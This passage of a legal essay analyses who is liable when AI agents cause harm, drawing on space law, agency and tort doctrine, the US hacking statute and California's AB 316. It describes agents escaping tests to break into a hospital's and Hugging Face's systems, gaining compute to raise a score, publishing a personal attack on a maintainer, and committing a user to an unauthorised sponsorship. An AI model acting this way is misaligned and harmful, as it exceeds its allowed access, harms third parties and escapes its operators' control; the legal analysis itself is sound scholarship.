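The harm would now be significant on almost any definition, and the United States would find it very hard to deny that it knew of the risk. OpenAI publicly reported the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July 2026. Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* uses that date as its starting point for Australian clients. Three days later, Australia's cyber-intelligence agency issued a notice that referred to recently released Five Eyes guidance on the security risks of AI agents (ASD, 2026). On 11 August, the agency issued a further notice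 warning that agents may find loopholes that achieve an objective in ways the user never intended, and linking weak boundaries and exploitable software to unsafe actions (ASD, 2026). Albanese later told the United Nations about Medicare.

These warnings would change what counts as reasonable as well as what the United States should have known. The seabed chamber's point about new knowledge applies here. A government that left testing to the companies in June might have been diligent by the standards of the time, but it would look careless if it had still done nothing by the following year. The United States might say that six months is too short to pass a law. That would be a fair point about a licensing system, but less so about simpler steps, such as asking the largest developers how they isolate their tests and whom they would call if an agent got out.

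Australia would still face the argument that due diligence does not bind states in cyberspace, and its cautious 2017 statement would not help. It would do best to rely on the general rule in *Corfu Channel* and argue that knowledge of a specific, repeated risk is enough. A court that accepted the *Tallinn Manual*'s narrower view would probably dismiss the claim if nobody in the American government knew of the attack before it ended.

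Even a court that accepted the broader view would dismiss the claim if the United States had made and enforced sensible rules and inspected the company, and the agent had escaped through a flaw that no inspector could have found. The hospital would then have to recover its $3 million from the company.

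## Claims against states under the Space Liability Convention, and whether the model suits AI

If a falling satellite had wrecked the hospital's servers, State A would owe State B compensation because it had launched the satellite, whether or not it had been careful. This rule comes from the United Nations' *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1971), usually called the Space Liability Convention. A similar treaty for AI would help victims who otherwise get nothing when a firm cannot pay and its home state has met its duty of due diligence.

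### Who pays, and for what

Only a "launching state" can be liable. Article I defines this as a state that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. One object can have several launching states. In an example from Perry (2025), *To Boldly Go Where No Law Has Gone Before*, a satellite that Germany and France build and launch from Kazakhstan has three. Article V makes launching states of the same object jointly and severally liable, so a victim's state can demand full compensation from any of them, and the one that pays can recover shares from the others.

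The Convention defines damage as loss of life, personal injury, other harm to health, and loss of or damage to property. The standard of liability depends on where the damage happens. Under Article II, a launching state is absolutely liable for damage its space object causes on the ground or to an aircraft in flight. Under Article III, if its object damages another state's space object somewhere other than on the ground, it pays only if it, or someone for whom it is responsible, was at fault. The rule is stricter for damage on the ground because people there, unlike satellite operators, have taken no part in the activity.

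Article IV covers collisions that harm a third country. Suppose an Indian and a Brazilian satellite collide and the wreckage destroys a $12 million warehouse in Kenya. Kenya can claim the full amount from either state without proving fault. India and Brazil then divide the cost according to fault. If India was three-quarters to blame, it pays $9 million and Brazil pays $3 million. If nobody can establish their shares of the fault, each pays $6 million.

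Article VI allows one defence to absolute liability. A launching state escapes liability to the extent that it proves gross negligence, or an intention to cause damage, on the part of the claimant state or the people it represents. Ordinary carelessness by the victim is not enough. The defence is unavailable if the damage came from activities that broke international law.

Article VII excludes the launching state's own nationals and foreigners who help operate the object or come to the launch or recovery area by invitation. All of them have to rely on national law.

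### Private launches and the Outer Space Treaty

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 covers private companies, which the Convention does not mention. Under Article VI of the treaty, states bear international responsibility for "national activities in outer space", including those of private bodies, and must authorise and continually supervise private activities. Pedrazzi (2008), in *Outer Space, Liability for Damage*, describes this as a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to ban private activity in space, and the United States, which wanted to leave it free. Article VII of the treaty makes launching states liable for damage, and the later Convention sets out the details.

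On the usual reading, Article VI makes a private company's space activities the state's own. *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024), a working group report from the International Institute of Space Law, observes that this removes the attribution problem. If the same rule applied to AI tests, State B would not need to argue about effective control when a private firm's agent broke into the hospital. Pedrazzi has defended a narrower reading, under which the state answers only for failing to authorise or supervise the company properly. This reading would bring Article VI close to a due diligence standard, but he acknowledges that most lawyers reject it.

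The Liability Convention does not clearly cover every private launch. If a company launches a rocket from Florida, the United States is a launching state because it provides the territory. A launch from a platform on the high seas uses no state's territory, and some scholars conclude that the Convention does not cover it. The prevailing view is that the company's launch counts as a launch by its home state under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty. An AI treaty would need a similar rule, since a firm can rent servers almost anywhere.

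### How a state makes a claim

The hospital could not itself bring a claim under the Convention. Its own state may claim first. If that state does not, the state where the damage happened may claim, and if neither does, the state where the victim permanently lives may.

A state makes its claim through diplomatic channels, normally within one year of the damage or of identifying the launching state. If the claimant did not know the facts, the year runs from when it learned them or should reasonably have learned them. This rule would suit AI well. Australia heard about the Medicare breach 83 days late, and under this rule those days would not have counted against its time to claim.

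The victim and its state do not have to try the launching state's courts before claiming under the Convention, but they cannot pursue claims for the same damage through both at once. If a year of negotiation fails, either state can call for a three-member Claims Commission. Each state appoints one member, and the two states jointly choose the chair. The commission has a year to decide, unless it needs longer.

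If both sides used all the time allowed, the claims commission's decision could come three and a half years after the accident. It would bind the states only if they had agreed to that. Otherwise, they would only have to consider it in good faith. Pedrazzi calls this procedure the Convention's main flaw. No state has ever set up a commission.

### Cosmos 954

On 24 January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet military satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, entered the atmosphere off Canada's west coast and broke up, scattering debris over the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. The Soviet Union had given Canada no warning. Its ambassador said later that day that any pollution would be insignificant, but searchers found some fragments radioactive enough to kill.

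Canada searched for the debris until October. The Government of Canada's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981) includes the statement of claim, which gives the costs of each phase of the operation.

| Phase | Total cost (C$) | Amount claimed (C$) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 January to 20 April 1978 | 12,048,239.11 | 4,414,348.86 |
| 21 April to 15 October 1978 | 1,921,904.55 | 1,626,825.84 |
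| Both phases | 13,970,143.66 | 6,041,174.70 |

Schwartz and Berlin explain the difference between the columns in *After the Fall* (1982). Canada left out what it would have spent on the same staff and equipment anyway, and it asked for no interest.

Pedrazzi dates the claim to 23 January 1979, one day before the one-year deadline. Schwartz and Berlin date it to 23 March, which would have been too late for a first claim, although the Convention lets a state revise a claim and add documents after the deadline.

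The debris had hit nobody and destroyed no buildings, so Canada had to explain what the damage was. It argued that radioactive fragments had damaged property by making part of its territory unfit for use, and that searching for them was therefore a reasonable way to limit the harm.

Canada also relied on arguments from outside the Convention. It claimed that the satellite had violated Canadian sovereignty merely by trespassing, and that absolute liability had become a general principle of international law for high-risk activities. If the second claim were right, State B might be able to use the principle against State A without an AI treaty. But State B should not rely on it, because Canada supported it mainly with treaties that states had chosen to join, and the seabed chamber's 2011 opinion is evidence against it.

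The two governments negotiated in three sessions during 1980. On 2 April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half of the claim and a little over a fifth of what Canada had spent. The settlement protocol does not mention the Convention and contains no admission of liability.

The settlement therefore left open whether the cost of a search counts as damage, and how a commission would calculate it. In 1992 the UN General Assembly adopted principles on nuclear power in space under which compensation includes properly documented costs of search, recovery and clean-up. The principles are not binding, but Pedrazzi thinks they removed the doubt. They do not cover accidents that don't involve nuclear power.

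In *Autonomizing Outer Space*, Li (2025) treats the case as a success because the two states could discuss the amount without first arguing about fault. That is a real advantage, but Canada still waited more than three years for half of a modest claim, even though the Soviet Union had admitted that the satellite was its own. Canada's claim remains the only one any state has made under the Convention.

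### Collisions and autonomous satellites

On 10 February 2009 a dead Russian military satellite, Cosmos 2251, collided with Iridium 33, a working American communications satellite, almost 800 kilometres above Siberia. The collision destroyed both and left more than 2,000 pieces of debris large enough to track.

Because the collision happened in orbit, the United States would have had to prove fault. It could have argued that Russia left a useless satellite on a busy path. Russia could have replied that no binding rule required it to remove the satellite, and that only the American one could steer out of the way. The case was further complicated because a Russian rocket had put Iridium 33 into orbit, which arguably made Russia a launching state of both satellites. Neither country made a claim.

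The Convention does not define fault. According to Li, the negotiators left the definition out because collisions seemed unlikely and they did not want to delay the treaty. Perry adds that evidence of fault is hard to collect when the wreckage stays in space.

Fault is harder to establish when a satellite steers itself. Suppose State A's satellite detects a piece of debris, swerves without human approval, and destroys an $80 million satellite belonging to State B. Article III requires fault by the state or by persons for whom it is responsible, and software is not a person, so State B must look for a human mistake. It has a good case if engineers never tested whether the satellite might swerve into another one. If they tested this thoroughly and the software failed in a way nobody could have expected, State B probably bears the loss. The family of the infant injured by the household robot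 had the same problem with their negligence claim.

Li proposes classifying space systems by how much control people keep over them, with stricter safety standards for systems under less human control. A commission could then judge State A's conduct against those standards. Perry points out that a breach of existing guidelines, such as those on debris, might already serve as evidence of fault.

Under the Convention's present text, a launching state is absolutely liable for damage on the ground, even if onboard AI steered the satellite into a village. Li accepts that this rule should stay until certification standards exist, but would then make a state absolutely liable only if nobody had properly certified the AI, and otherwise liable only for fault. Li argues for the change on the grounds that states have less control over autonomous systems and that victims can now find out more about accidents.

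Neither argument seems strong enough to deny people on the ground the protection of absolute liability. The rule suited the case of Cosmos 954 even though nobody was controlling the satellite when it fell. Information about rockets may be easier to find than it was in 1972, but Hugging Face could not tell from its own logs whose AI model had attacked it.

### When a third party takes control

Suppose hackers in a third country seize a satellite that State A launched and crash it into a port in State B, causing $40 million of damage. State A owes the full amount. The defence in Article VI covers only conduct on the claimant's side, and the Convention gives State A no claim against the hackers.

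Perry accepts that holding the launching state liable works for the victim, because governments can afford to pay, but finds it unfair to that state and too easy on those who caused the harm. Under the law of the sea, by contrast, a state that captures a foreign ship becomes responsible for it, because responsibility depends on who controls the ship.

One proposed solution relies on Article XII, which requires compensation to accord with international law and "the principles of justice and equity". A commission might decide that making an innocent state pay is not equitable. But Article XII governs how much a liable state owes, not whether it is liable. Also, if the launching state did not pay, the port would have to find the hackers, who might not have $40 million. State A at least had a chance to protect its satellite before launch.

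The equivalent for AI would be an outsider stealing a copy of a model or tricking an agent into attacking a hospital. Both are much easier than bringing down a satellite. A government might accept the hijacking rule for a few hundred satellites, but probably not for every AI agent on its territory.

### Finding a launching state for AI

An AI treaty would have to decide which state pays. The hospital case is simple, because a firm in State A both trained the model and ran the test. Often, though, a company in one country trains a model, a company in another adapts it, and a bank in a third runs it on servers in a fourth.

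The International Institute of Space Law's working group considered a satellite whose operator, AI developer, cloud server and data centre were in four different states, and could not agree on which state should be responsible for it under Article VI. One member thought the developer's state could be responsible, since it may be the only one able to supervise updates to the software. Others preferred the state that controls and operates the satellite.

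The operating state seems the better choice for AI agents. Starting an agent resembles a launch because somebody does it at a particular time, for a purpose, and usually leaves a record. Training a model is more like manufacturing a satellite. When states were negotiating the Convention, Japan's delegation considered that manufacturing a space object does not by itself count as procuring its launch.

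Li would widen the definition of a launching state to include states, and even private companies, that procure or control the AI running a spacecraft. The proposal covers only space, but a test based on control could also work on Earth. Making companies directly liable under the treaty would be a bigger change, because the hospital would have a claim against the company as well as the state.

Copying is a stronger reason not to assign liability to the state where a developer trained the model. A launching state stays liable after someone sells its satellite in orbit, so some states require their permission for such a sale. No government can control transfers this way once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. If 10,000 people in 60 countries download them, the training state would have to pay for harm done by any of those copies, for as long as anybody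 runs them. It would also have to pay for harm done with stolen weights.

A rule based on where people run the agent avoids this problem, but a firm could then move its riskiest tests to a country outside the treaty, just as a company might launch rockets from the high seas. The treaty would therefore need to make the firm's home state liable as well, and let the two states divide the cost.

### The harm that a treaty would cover

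Most AI incidents so far have involved data or money, while the Convention covers injury and property. Perry concludes that it does not cover purely economic loss, and Pedrazzi thinks its drafters mainly had physical impact or contamination in mind. Applying the Convention's definition of damage to the hospital's losses gives a mixed result.

| Loss | Amount | Would the definition cover it? |
|---|---|---|
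| The patient's care, lost earnings and suffering | $1,600,000 | Yes, if late treatment is a direct enough result of the crash |
| Rebuilding the servers | $300,000 | Probably, if corrupted systems count as damaged property |
| Investigators | $200,000 | Uncertain, like Canada's search costs |
| Income from postponed operations | $900,000 | Uncertain, and not if it counts as purely economic loss |

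The definition would be of little use in the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents, where the agents mainly obtained data. Hugging Face is also an American company, so the rule against claims by the launching state's own nationals would have excluded it.

Negotiators could write a wider definition of damage, but covering all financial loss would make states liable for bad investment advice and cancelled orders. A more realistic treaty might add the reasonable cost of investigating an intrusion and repairing the damage. Canada claimed similar costs after Cosmos 954, and Australia could have used such a provision to recover what its officials spent on the Medicare breach.

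States would also need to reconsider the defence of gross negligence. Good maintenance does not stop a satellite from hitting a house, but an agent often gets in because the victim's security is weak. Under the Convention's rule, State A would still pay in full if the hospital had installed a security update a few days late. It would pay less only if the hospital had been grossly negligent, for example by leaving patient records behind a default password. States would probably insist on a lower threshold for reducing liability.

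### Proving where the agent came from

Even under absolute liability, a claimant must prove whose object did the damage. Canada had little trouble doing so because the Soviet Union had placed the satellite in orbit publicly and one of the fragments had Cyrillic writing on it. A separate 1975 treaty requires launching states to register their space objects.

An AI agent leaves no wreckage by which to trace it. A register of agent identifiers would help where operators follow the rules, but experience with registering space objects suggests that it would be incomplete. Perry reports that states do not register many of their military space objects, and that much of the smaller debris in orbit is untraceable.

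Scholars have proposed market-share liability for damage by untraceable debris, with each state paying in proportion to the debris it has probably created. Under a similar rule for AI, three states hosting 50%, 30% and 20% of the world's agents might pay $5 million, $3 million and $2 million of a $10 million loss that nobody can trace. Perry warns that such a rule should not make states pay for damage by natural objects such as meteoroids. Damage by human hackers would raise the same difficulty for AI, because a hospital that cannot tell whose agent broke into its systems may also be unable to prove that the intruder was an agent.

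### Whether states would and should agree

The Convention took almost a decade to negotiate, even though two governments then dominated space activity and each could imagine the other's debris harming it. Perry notes that the United States, Russia and China are all parties. An AI treaty without the United States and China would be of little use, because so many of the leading developers are there.

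A government in favour of such a treaty would first argue that the hospital did not choose to take part in State A's AI industry and gets little benefit from the test. Pedrazzi sees the same idea behind the Convention, which redistributes the cost of dangerous activities that benefit humanity. State A can pay, and it is easier to find than a small firm that may have closed. It can then recover the money from the firm under its own law, as Austria, South Korea, the United Kingdom and several other countries can after a space accident.

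States might also be able to afford the cost. If State A has five escapes a year, as in the earlier example, and each does as much damage as the hospital escape, the state would owe $15 million a year, which is a small sum for a rich country with a large AI industry.

An opponent would answer that average harm is a poor measure of the danger, because one agent, or many copies of it, could shut down hundreds of hospitals at once, and the Convention has no upper limit on compensation. States accepted that open-ended liability for satellites but have faced only one claim in more than fifty years, so space law has very little experience of paying claims. AI agents, by contrast, produced several incidents in a single summer. The opponent could add that most agents do harmless office work, so a rule designed for rockets and reactors should not apply to all of them.

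These objections are strong against a treaty covering every AI system, but weaker against a narrow one. A narrow treaty might cover only tests of powerful agents with their safeguards off, and compensate only for injury, property damage and the cost of repairs. Such tests are few enough for a state to license, and the firms that run them know they are dangerous. The treaty could also cap compensation for each incident. State A would still pay for some accidents that no reasonable inspection could have prevented, but the rule is meant to cover such accidents.

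### Putting the operator first

The International Law Commission took a different approach to hazardous activities in general. Under its 2006 principles on allocating loss, each state should ensure that foreign victims receive prompt and adequate compensation. The operator should be liable without proof of fault and should have insurance or other financial security. If these are not enough to compensate victims adequately, the state should ensure that additional money is available.

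The principles are not binding. Like the Commission's articles on prevention, they are limited to physical consequences, so State A could deny that they cover an AI test. But their order of payment addresses Perry's complaint that the Convention lets the responsible company avoid direct liability. The International Institute of Space Law's working group recommends a similar system for AI in spacecraft, with strict liability for operators, compulsory insurance, and an international fund for damage above the insured amount.

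Suppose the firm in the hospital case can pay only $1 million of the $3 million. Under a rule of due diligence, State A owes nothing if it was careful, and the victims lose $2 million. Under a treaty that copied the Convention's standard of liability and covered all of these losses, State A pays $3 million and tries to recover $1 million from the firm. Under the 2006 approach, the firm pays its $1 million first, and State A should make sure that the other $2 million is available.

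The last arrangement suits AI better. The victims can recover as much as under the space model, and State A does not have to pay compensation that the firm can afford. It would work only if State A turned the principles into law, because the hospital cannot enforce a recommendation. Until then, the hospital has to sue the firm under ordinary private law.

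## Deciding whether the system's act counts as the firm's own

If the hospital sues, the firm may argue that the agent, not the firm, broke into the network. That defence has little chance of succeeding where a firm used the agent for its own work. It is stronger when a claim or criminal charge depends on what the firm knew or intended, because nobody at the firm chose the hospital as a target.

The hospital's lawyer could treat the agent as the firm's tool, as the equivalent of an employee, or as a representative with authority to bind the firm. The choice matters most when an agent exceeds its instructions.

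### The agent as a tool

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when a program malfunctions in a way its user did not expect. On this view, the firm cannot disown the break-in just because the agent went beyond the test. But people are not automatically liable for all the harm their instruments cause, so the hospital would still have to prove carelessness or show that a rule of strict liability applies.

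A Canadian tribunal took a similar view of a chatbot. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket immediately and apply for the reduction within 90 days. According to another page on the site, the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Air Canada refused a refund, and Moffatt complained to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims.

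In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

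The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that was doing the job the airline had given it, answering customers. Rivers also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so the case against the airline did not rest only on treating the chatbot's words as its own.

Sometimes several firms contribute to the same tool. In *Machines Without Principals* (2014), David Vladeck thinks anyone who helps develop a machine and shape its decision-making may be responsible for its wrongful acts, though fully autonomous machines may need different treatment. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), thinks the leading laboratories are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, but that companies that host or deploy a model may deserve a share.

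### The agent as an employee

Vicarious liability would suit the hospital better. If a human tester at the firm had broken into the hospital to improve a test score, the hospital might recover damages from the firm without showing that any manager was careless.

English law does not extend this rule to software, and United States law looks much the same. Voss (2026), in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, reports that Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks the rule is unavailable because models are neither people nor employees. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable Through Existing Tort Doctrines*, is more hopeful and thinks AI has not displaced established rules, including employers' liability. A court that agreed with her would still need to decide what counts as a wrong by software, since negligence normally compares the employee with a reasonable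 person.

Even if a court took that step, an employer is liable only for wrongs within the scope of the job. In Weil's example, a nightclub is liable for a bouncer who handles a customer too roughly at the door but not for one who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. The hospital agent resembles the rough bouncer because it was pursuing the score the firm had told it to, though by means the firm did not want.

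American lawyers call a small departure from the job a "detour" and a complete departure a "frolic". A delivery driver who stops for coffee is on a detour, and her employer remains liable for her driving. If she takes the van to another city for a weekend with friends, she is on a frolic, and her employer is normally not liable.

The frolic exception makes sense because employees have private lives. Software does not, so a court has no private purpose to weigh against the firm's business. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its contribution. If a human programmer had written the attack, a court could ask whether he did it out of spite or as part of his work. Because an agent wrote it, the court could consider only the purposes of the person who started the agent, who had told it to fix bugs, respond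 to other users and blog.

A frolic rule for software could also reward poor control, because a firm would be liable for its agent's small departures from its task but not for large ones. After a large departure, the victim could not sue the software itself, as the victim of a human frolic can sue the employee.

*Acting with AI* (Yao 2026) argues that the exception fits some AI systems. Yao uses the term "computational frolic" for cases where an agent replaces its task with a new goal that no person approved. In these cases, Yao would release the user from liability and hold the developer strictly liable for designing a system that could change its goal in this way. This answers the worry that no one could be held liable, provided that strict product liability applies to software, which is disputed.

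The hospital agent would probably not be on a frolic under Yao's test. A court would look in the agent's logs for a chain of steps connecting the harmful act to the assigned task, and here the chain is clear because more computing power meant a better score.

Yao draws on the rule on independent contractors for cases where an AI agent keeps to its task but chooses unauthorised means. Someone who controls how a worker does the job is usually an employer, while someone who asks only for a result is usually a contractor's client and is not liable for the contractor's methods. Yao compares the agent's user to the client and would place liability on the developer or deployer that gave the agent dangerous abilities without suitable limits.

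The comparison makes no difference in the hospital case, because one firm built and ran the agent. It matters more if a bank buys an agent and lets it act on customers' accounts. The more freedom the bank gives the agent, the more the bank resembles a client who leaves the methods to a contractor. Yao partly answers this objection by accepting that a user who knowingly grants broad authority may share the fault. But a human contractor, unlike an AI agent, is a separate person with his own money or insurance.

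### The agent as a representative

A company's representative can also bind it to a contract. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the American definition of agency, under which a principal and an agent both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) points out that software cannot consent, so it does not meet this definition. Courts could still apply the rules on an agent's authority by analogy.

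Actual authority covers what the principal has allowed the agent to do. Apparent authority covers what an outsider reasonably believes the principal has allowed, based on what the principal said or did.

Yao illustrates the difference with the case of Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, or about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

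The agent had no actual authority to buy a sponsorship. Whether it had apparent authority would depend on what Heyneman had led the organisers to believe, because an agent cannot create apparent authority merely by claiming to have it. The organisers would have a good argument if he had told them that the agent handled all his business, but a poor one if they knew only that an unfamiliar program was sending emails.

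Most American states have a simpler rule for electronic contracts. According to profhoffman (2026), a contract scholar's newsletter, 49 state legislatures have adopted statutes that treat an electronic agent's acts as its deployer's, regardless of mental state. That could make it harder for a business to disown a bad bargain made by its software, though ordinary contract defences such as mistake may remain.

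None of this helps the hospital much, because it made no contract with the firm and nobody there relied on a belief that the firm had authorised the agent.

### Whose knowledge counts

Some legal claims depend on what a party knew, and the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide how to apply that test to trades made by two computer programs. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, cut off its supply of outside market prices. A trading program belonging to B2C2, one of its customers, then sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. The buyers were other customers whose positions the exchange's software was closing automatically. B2C2's programmer had set the extreme price as a fallback for when the program lacked enough market data.

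Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake about the price and that B2C2 knew it, which would have made the contracts void. But the programs had traded with each other, and no one at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened.

In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), the majority considered what the programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had not known that a buyer would accept his fallback price only by mistake, so the contracts stood and Quoine had broken its agreement with B2C2. Jonathan Mance, who dissented, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. In his view, such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

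The majority's approach works fairly well for a program that always gives the same output for the same input, because its programmer has decided in advance how it will respond. It suits a trained model less well, since no programmer writes out the steps. Under the majority's approach, the firm in the hospital case would probably count as knowing about the test but not about the break-in. Mance's approach would help the hospital more, but only in a claim where knowledge matters, and a negligence claim can succeed without proof that the firm knew.

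Gervais and Nay (2026) see less difficulty. In *The Phantom Agent*, they argue that courts infer intent from conduct and attribute it to companies, which have no minds, so legal intent has never simply described someone's state of mind. They would extend that practice to AI systems and hold the people behind those systems responsible. This is plausible for private law, where a judge mainly has to decide who bears a loss. It is a much larger step in criminal law, where a company's guilt usually depends on the intent of particular employees, as Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* explains.

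### Intent under the American hacking statute

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main federal law against hacking in the United States. It creates several crimes and also lets victims sue. For a civil claim based on the theft of information, SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) lists what the claimant must show:

1. The defendant intentionally accessed a computer.
2. The defendant had no authorisation, or exceeded it.
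3. The defendant thereby obtained information from a protected computer, a term that covers most computers connected to the internet.
4. The victim lost at least $5,000 within a year.

If the statute applied to the hospital's claim, the $300,000 cost of rebuilding the servers would be sixty times the amount needed to meet the last requirement, but the word "intentionally" would be harder to satisfy.

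After the incidents of 2026, the Associated Press put this question to former federal prosecutors and officials in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026). Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, noted that nothing suggested the companies had told their agents to enter anyone else's network. He thought it would be hard to attribute an agent's intention to the company, even if the agent had acted intentionally. Michael Zweiback, who once led the cybercrime section of the federal prosecutor's office in Los Angeles, was less doubtful, and thought the Justice Department had statutes it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly. He said the department would have to decide whether to make an example of one.

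One part of the CFAA punishes a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that a company might meet this standard by turning off a powerful model's safeguards, giving it the task of exploiting software flaws and leaving it some connection to the internet.

Two cases bear on whether a system's act counts as the firm's own. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court allowed a car owner's claim to proceed after the manufacturer sent a remote software update that caused unintended damage.

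Voss, a software developer rather than a lawyer, weakens the recklessness argument by pointing out that the statute first requires intentional access, and that recklessness concerns only the damage that follows. Both cases fit that reading, since Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers and Porsche meant to send its update to the car. But OpenAI meant its agents to attack targets inside a test. A prosecutor would have a better case against a firm whose managers ran the next test knowing that it was practically certain to reach outsiders.

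The government's stated priorities support the same conclusion. An executive order of June 2026 told prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. But FBI director Kash Patel told Congress in September that the bureau should pursue those who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". State officials may be more interested. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face intrusion. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive has no plans to sue, so the company itself is unlikely to test the law.

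### Amazon v. Perplexity

In August 2026, an appeals court considered AI agents under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company. Perplexity's web browser has an optional assistant that can look for products on Amazon at a user's request. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of its store, and Perplexity had declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued.

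The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted that order on 4 August. The assistant sends pictures of the user's screen to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers with the assistant's help. The CFAA applies to "whoever" gains access, which means a person or company, and the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

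The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's reading could turn ordinary shoppers into criminals. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case (Yona, 2026). The court refused Amazon's latest request on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

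The ruling is narrow. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges' warning that they were not deciding whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant in other contexts, including tort. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) stresses that the result depended on how the product worked and might differ for an agent that contacts another company's servers directly.

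This distinction would matter in the hospital case. No customer was involved, and the agent ran on the firm's own equipment. If the agent is only a tool, the firm is its obvious user. The ruling may therefore help the hospital show who gained access, but it does not help show that the firm did so intentionally.

### Judging the people behind the system by objective standards

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) begins with the risk that rules about intent could make AI a way to avoid liability. A newspaper that knowingly prints a lie about a politician can be liable for defamation. If a chatbot invents the same lie, a court may find that nobody knew it was false.

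Ayres and Balkin propose objective standards, which compare conduct with what the law expects, regardless of what anyone actually intended. A court might require reasonable care, impose strict liability, or presume that an actor intends the reasonably foreseeable results of its actions. Ayres and Balkin do not regard the program itself as the responsible actor, so the people and companies that design, deploy and use it would have to meet the standard. In a copyright case, for instance, a court would ask whether an AI company had done enough to reduce the risk of infringement, not whether a particular output was an intentional copy.

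Ayres and Balkin also argue that a business should not get a lighter duty of care by replacing a person with software. A reasonable-care standard only partly prevents this, because a careful firm may have to pay for a break-in by a human tester but not for one by an AI agent. Strict liability would remove the difference, as would a statute extending employers' liability to software.

The proposal is less suited to serious crimes. If courts presumed that OpenAI intended every foreseeable result of its test, "intentionally" in the CFAA would mean something close to "carelessly", and the rule of lenity weighs against that reading.

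### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, enacted by AB 316, has barred one defence in cases where a claimant alleges that AI caused harm. A defendant that developed, modified or used the AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The legislature's analysis, *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), confirms that the rule covers civil actions, so it does not affect prosecutions.

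The statute does not make anyone liable. The claimant must still prove every element of the claim, and the defendant keeps its other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. If California law governed the hospital's negligence claim, the statute would affect the firm's arguments as follows.

| The firm's argument | Does AB 316 allow it? |
|---|---|
| The agent acted by itself, so the firm is not liable | No |
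| The firm took reasonable care | Yes, because the hospital must still prove negligence |
| Nobody could have foreseen a break-in | Yes |
| The servers would have crashed that day anyway | Yes, as evidence about causation |
| A supplier's faulty software let the agent out | Yes, as evidence of another company's fault |

The last argument could save the firm a lot of money. If a court put 20% of the blame for the $3 million loss on the supplier, the firm might eventually bear only $2.4 million.

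The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". It would have barred Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was a separate entity, but that argument failed even without a statute. It is harder to say how courts will separate the first argument in the table from the third. A firm that can no longer blame the agent's independence may use the same evidence to argue that this independence made the break-in unforeseeable.

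### Making the AI a legal person

The law could also let the hospital sue the AI system itself. Lawrence Solum examined legal personhood for AI in a 1992 article. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the European Union consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they caused.

Supporters of legal personhood for AI can point out that the law already recognises persons without minds, such as companies. An AI person could own money, carry insurance and appear as a defendant. The family of the infant injured by the household robot might then have somebody to claim against, even though no human was careless.

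The main objection is that legal personhood could protect the firm instead of the victim. Suppose the firm registers its test agent as a legal person and gives it $100,000. If the agent causes $3 million of damage, the hospital and patient are left $2.9 million short unless they can recover the rest from the firm. The agent is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. Firms would have good reason to register their most dangerous systems as legal persons and keep the profits elsewhere.

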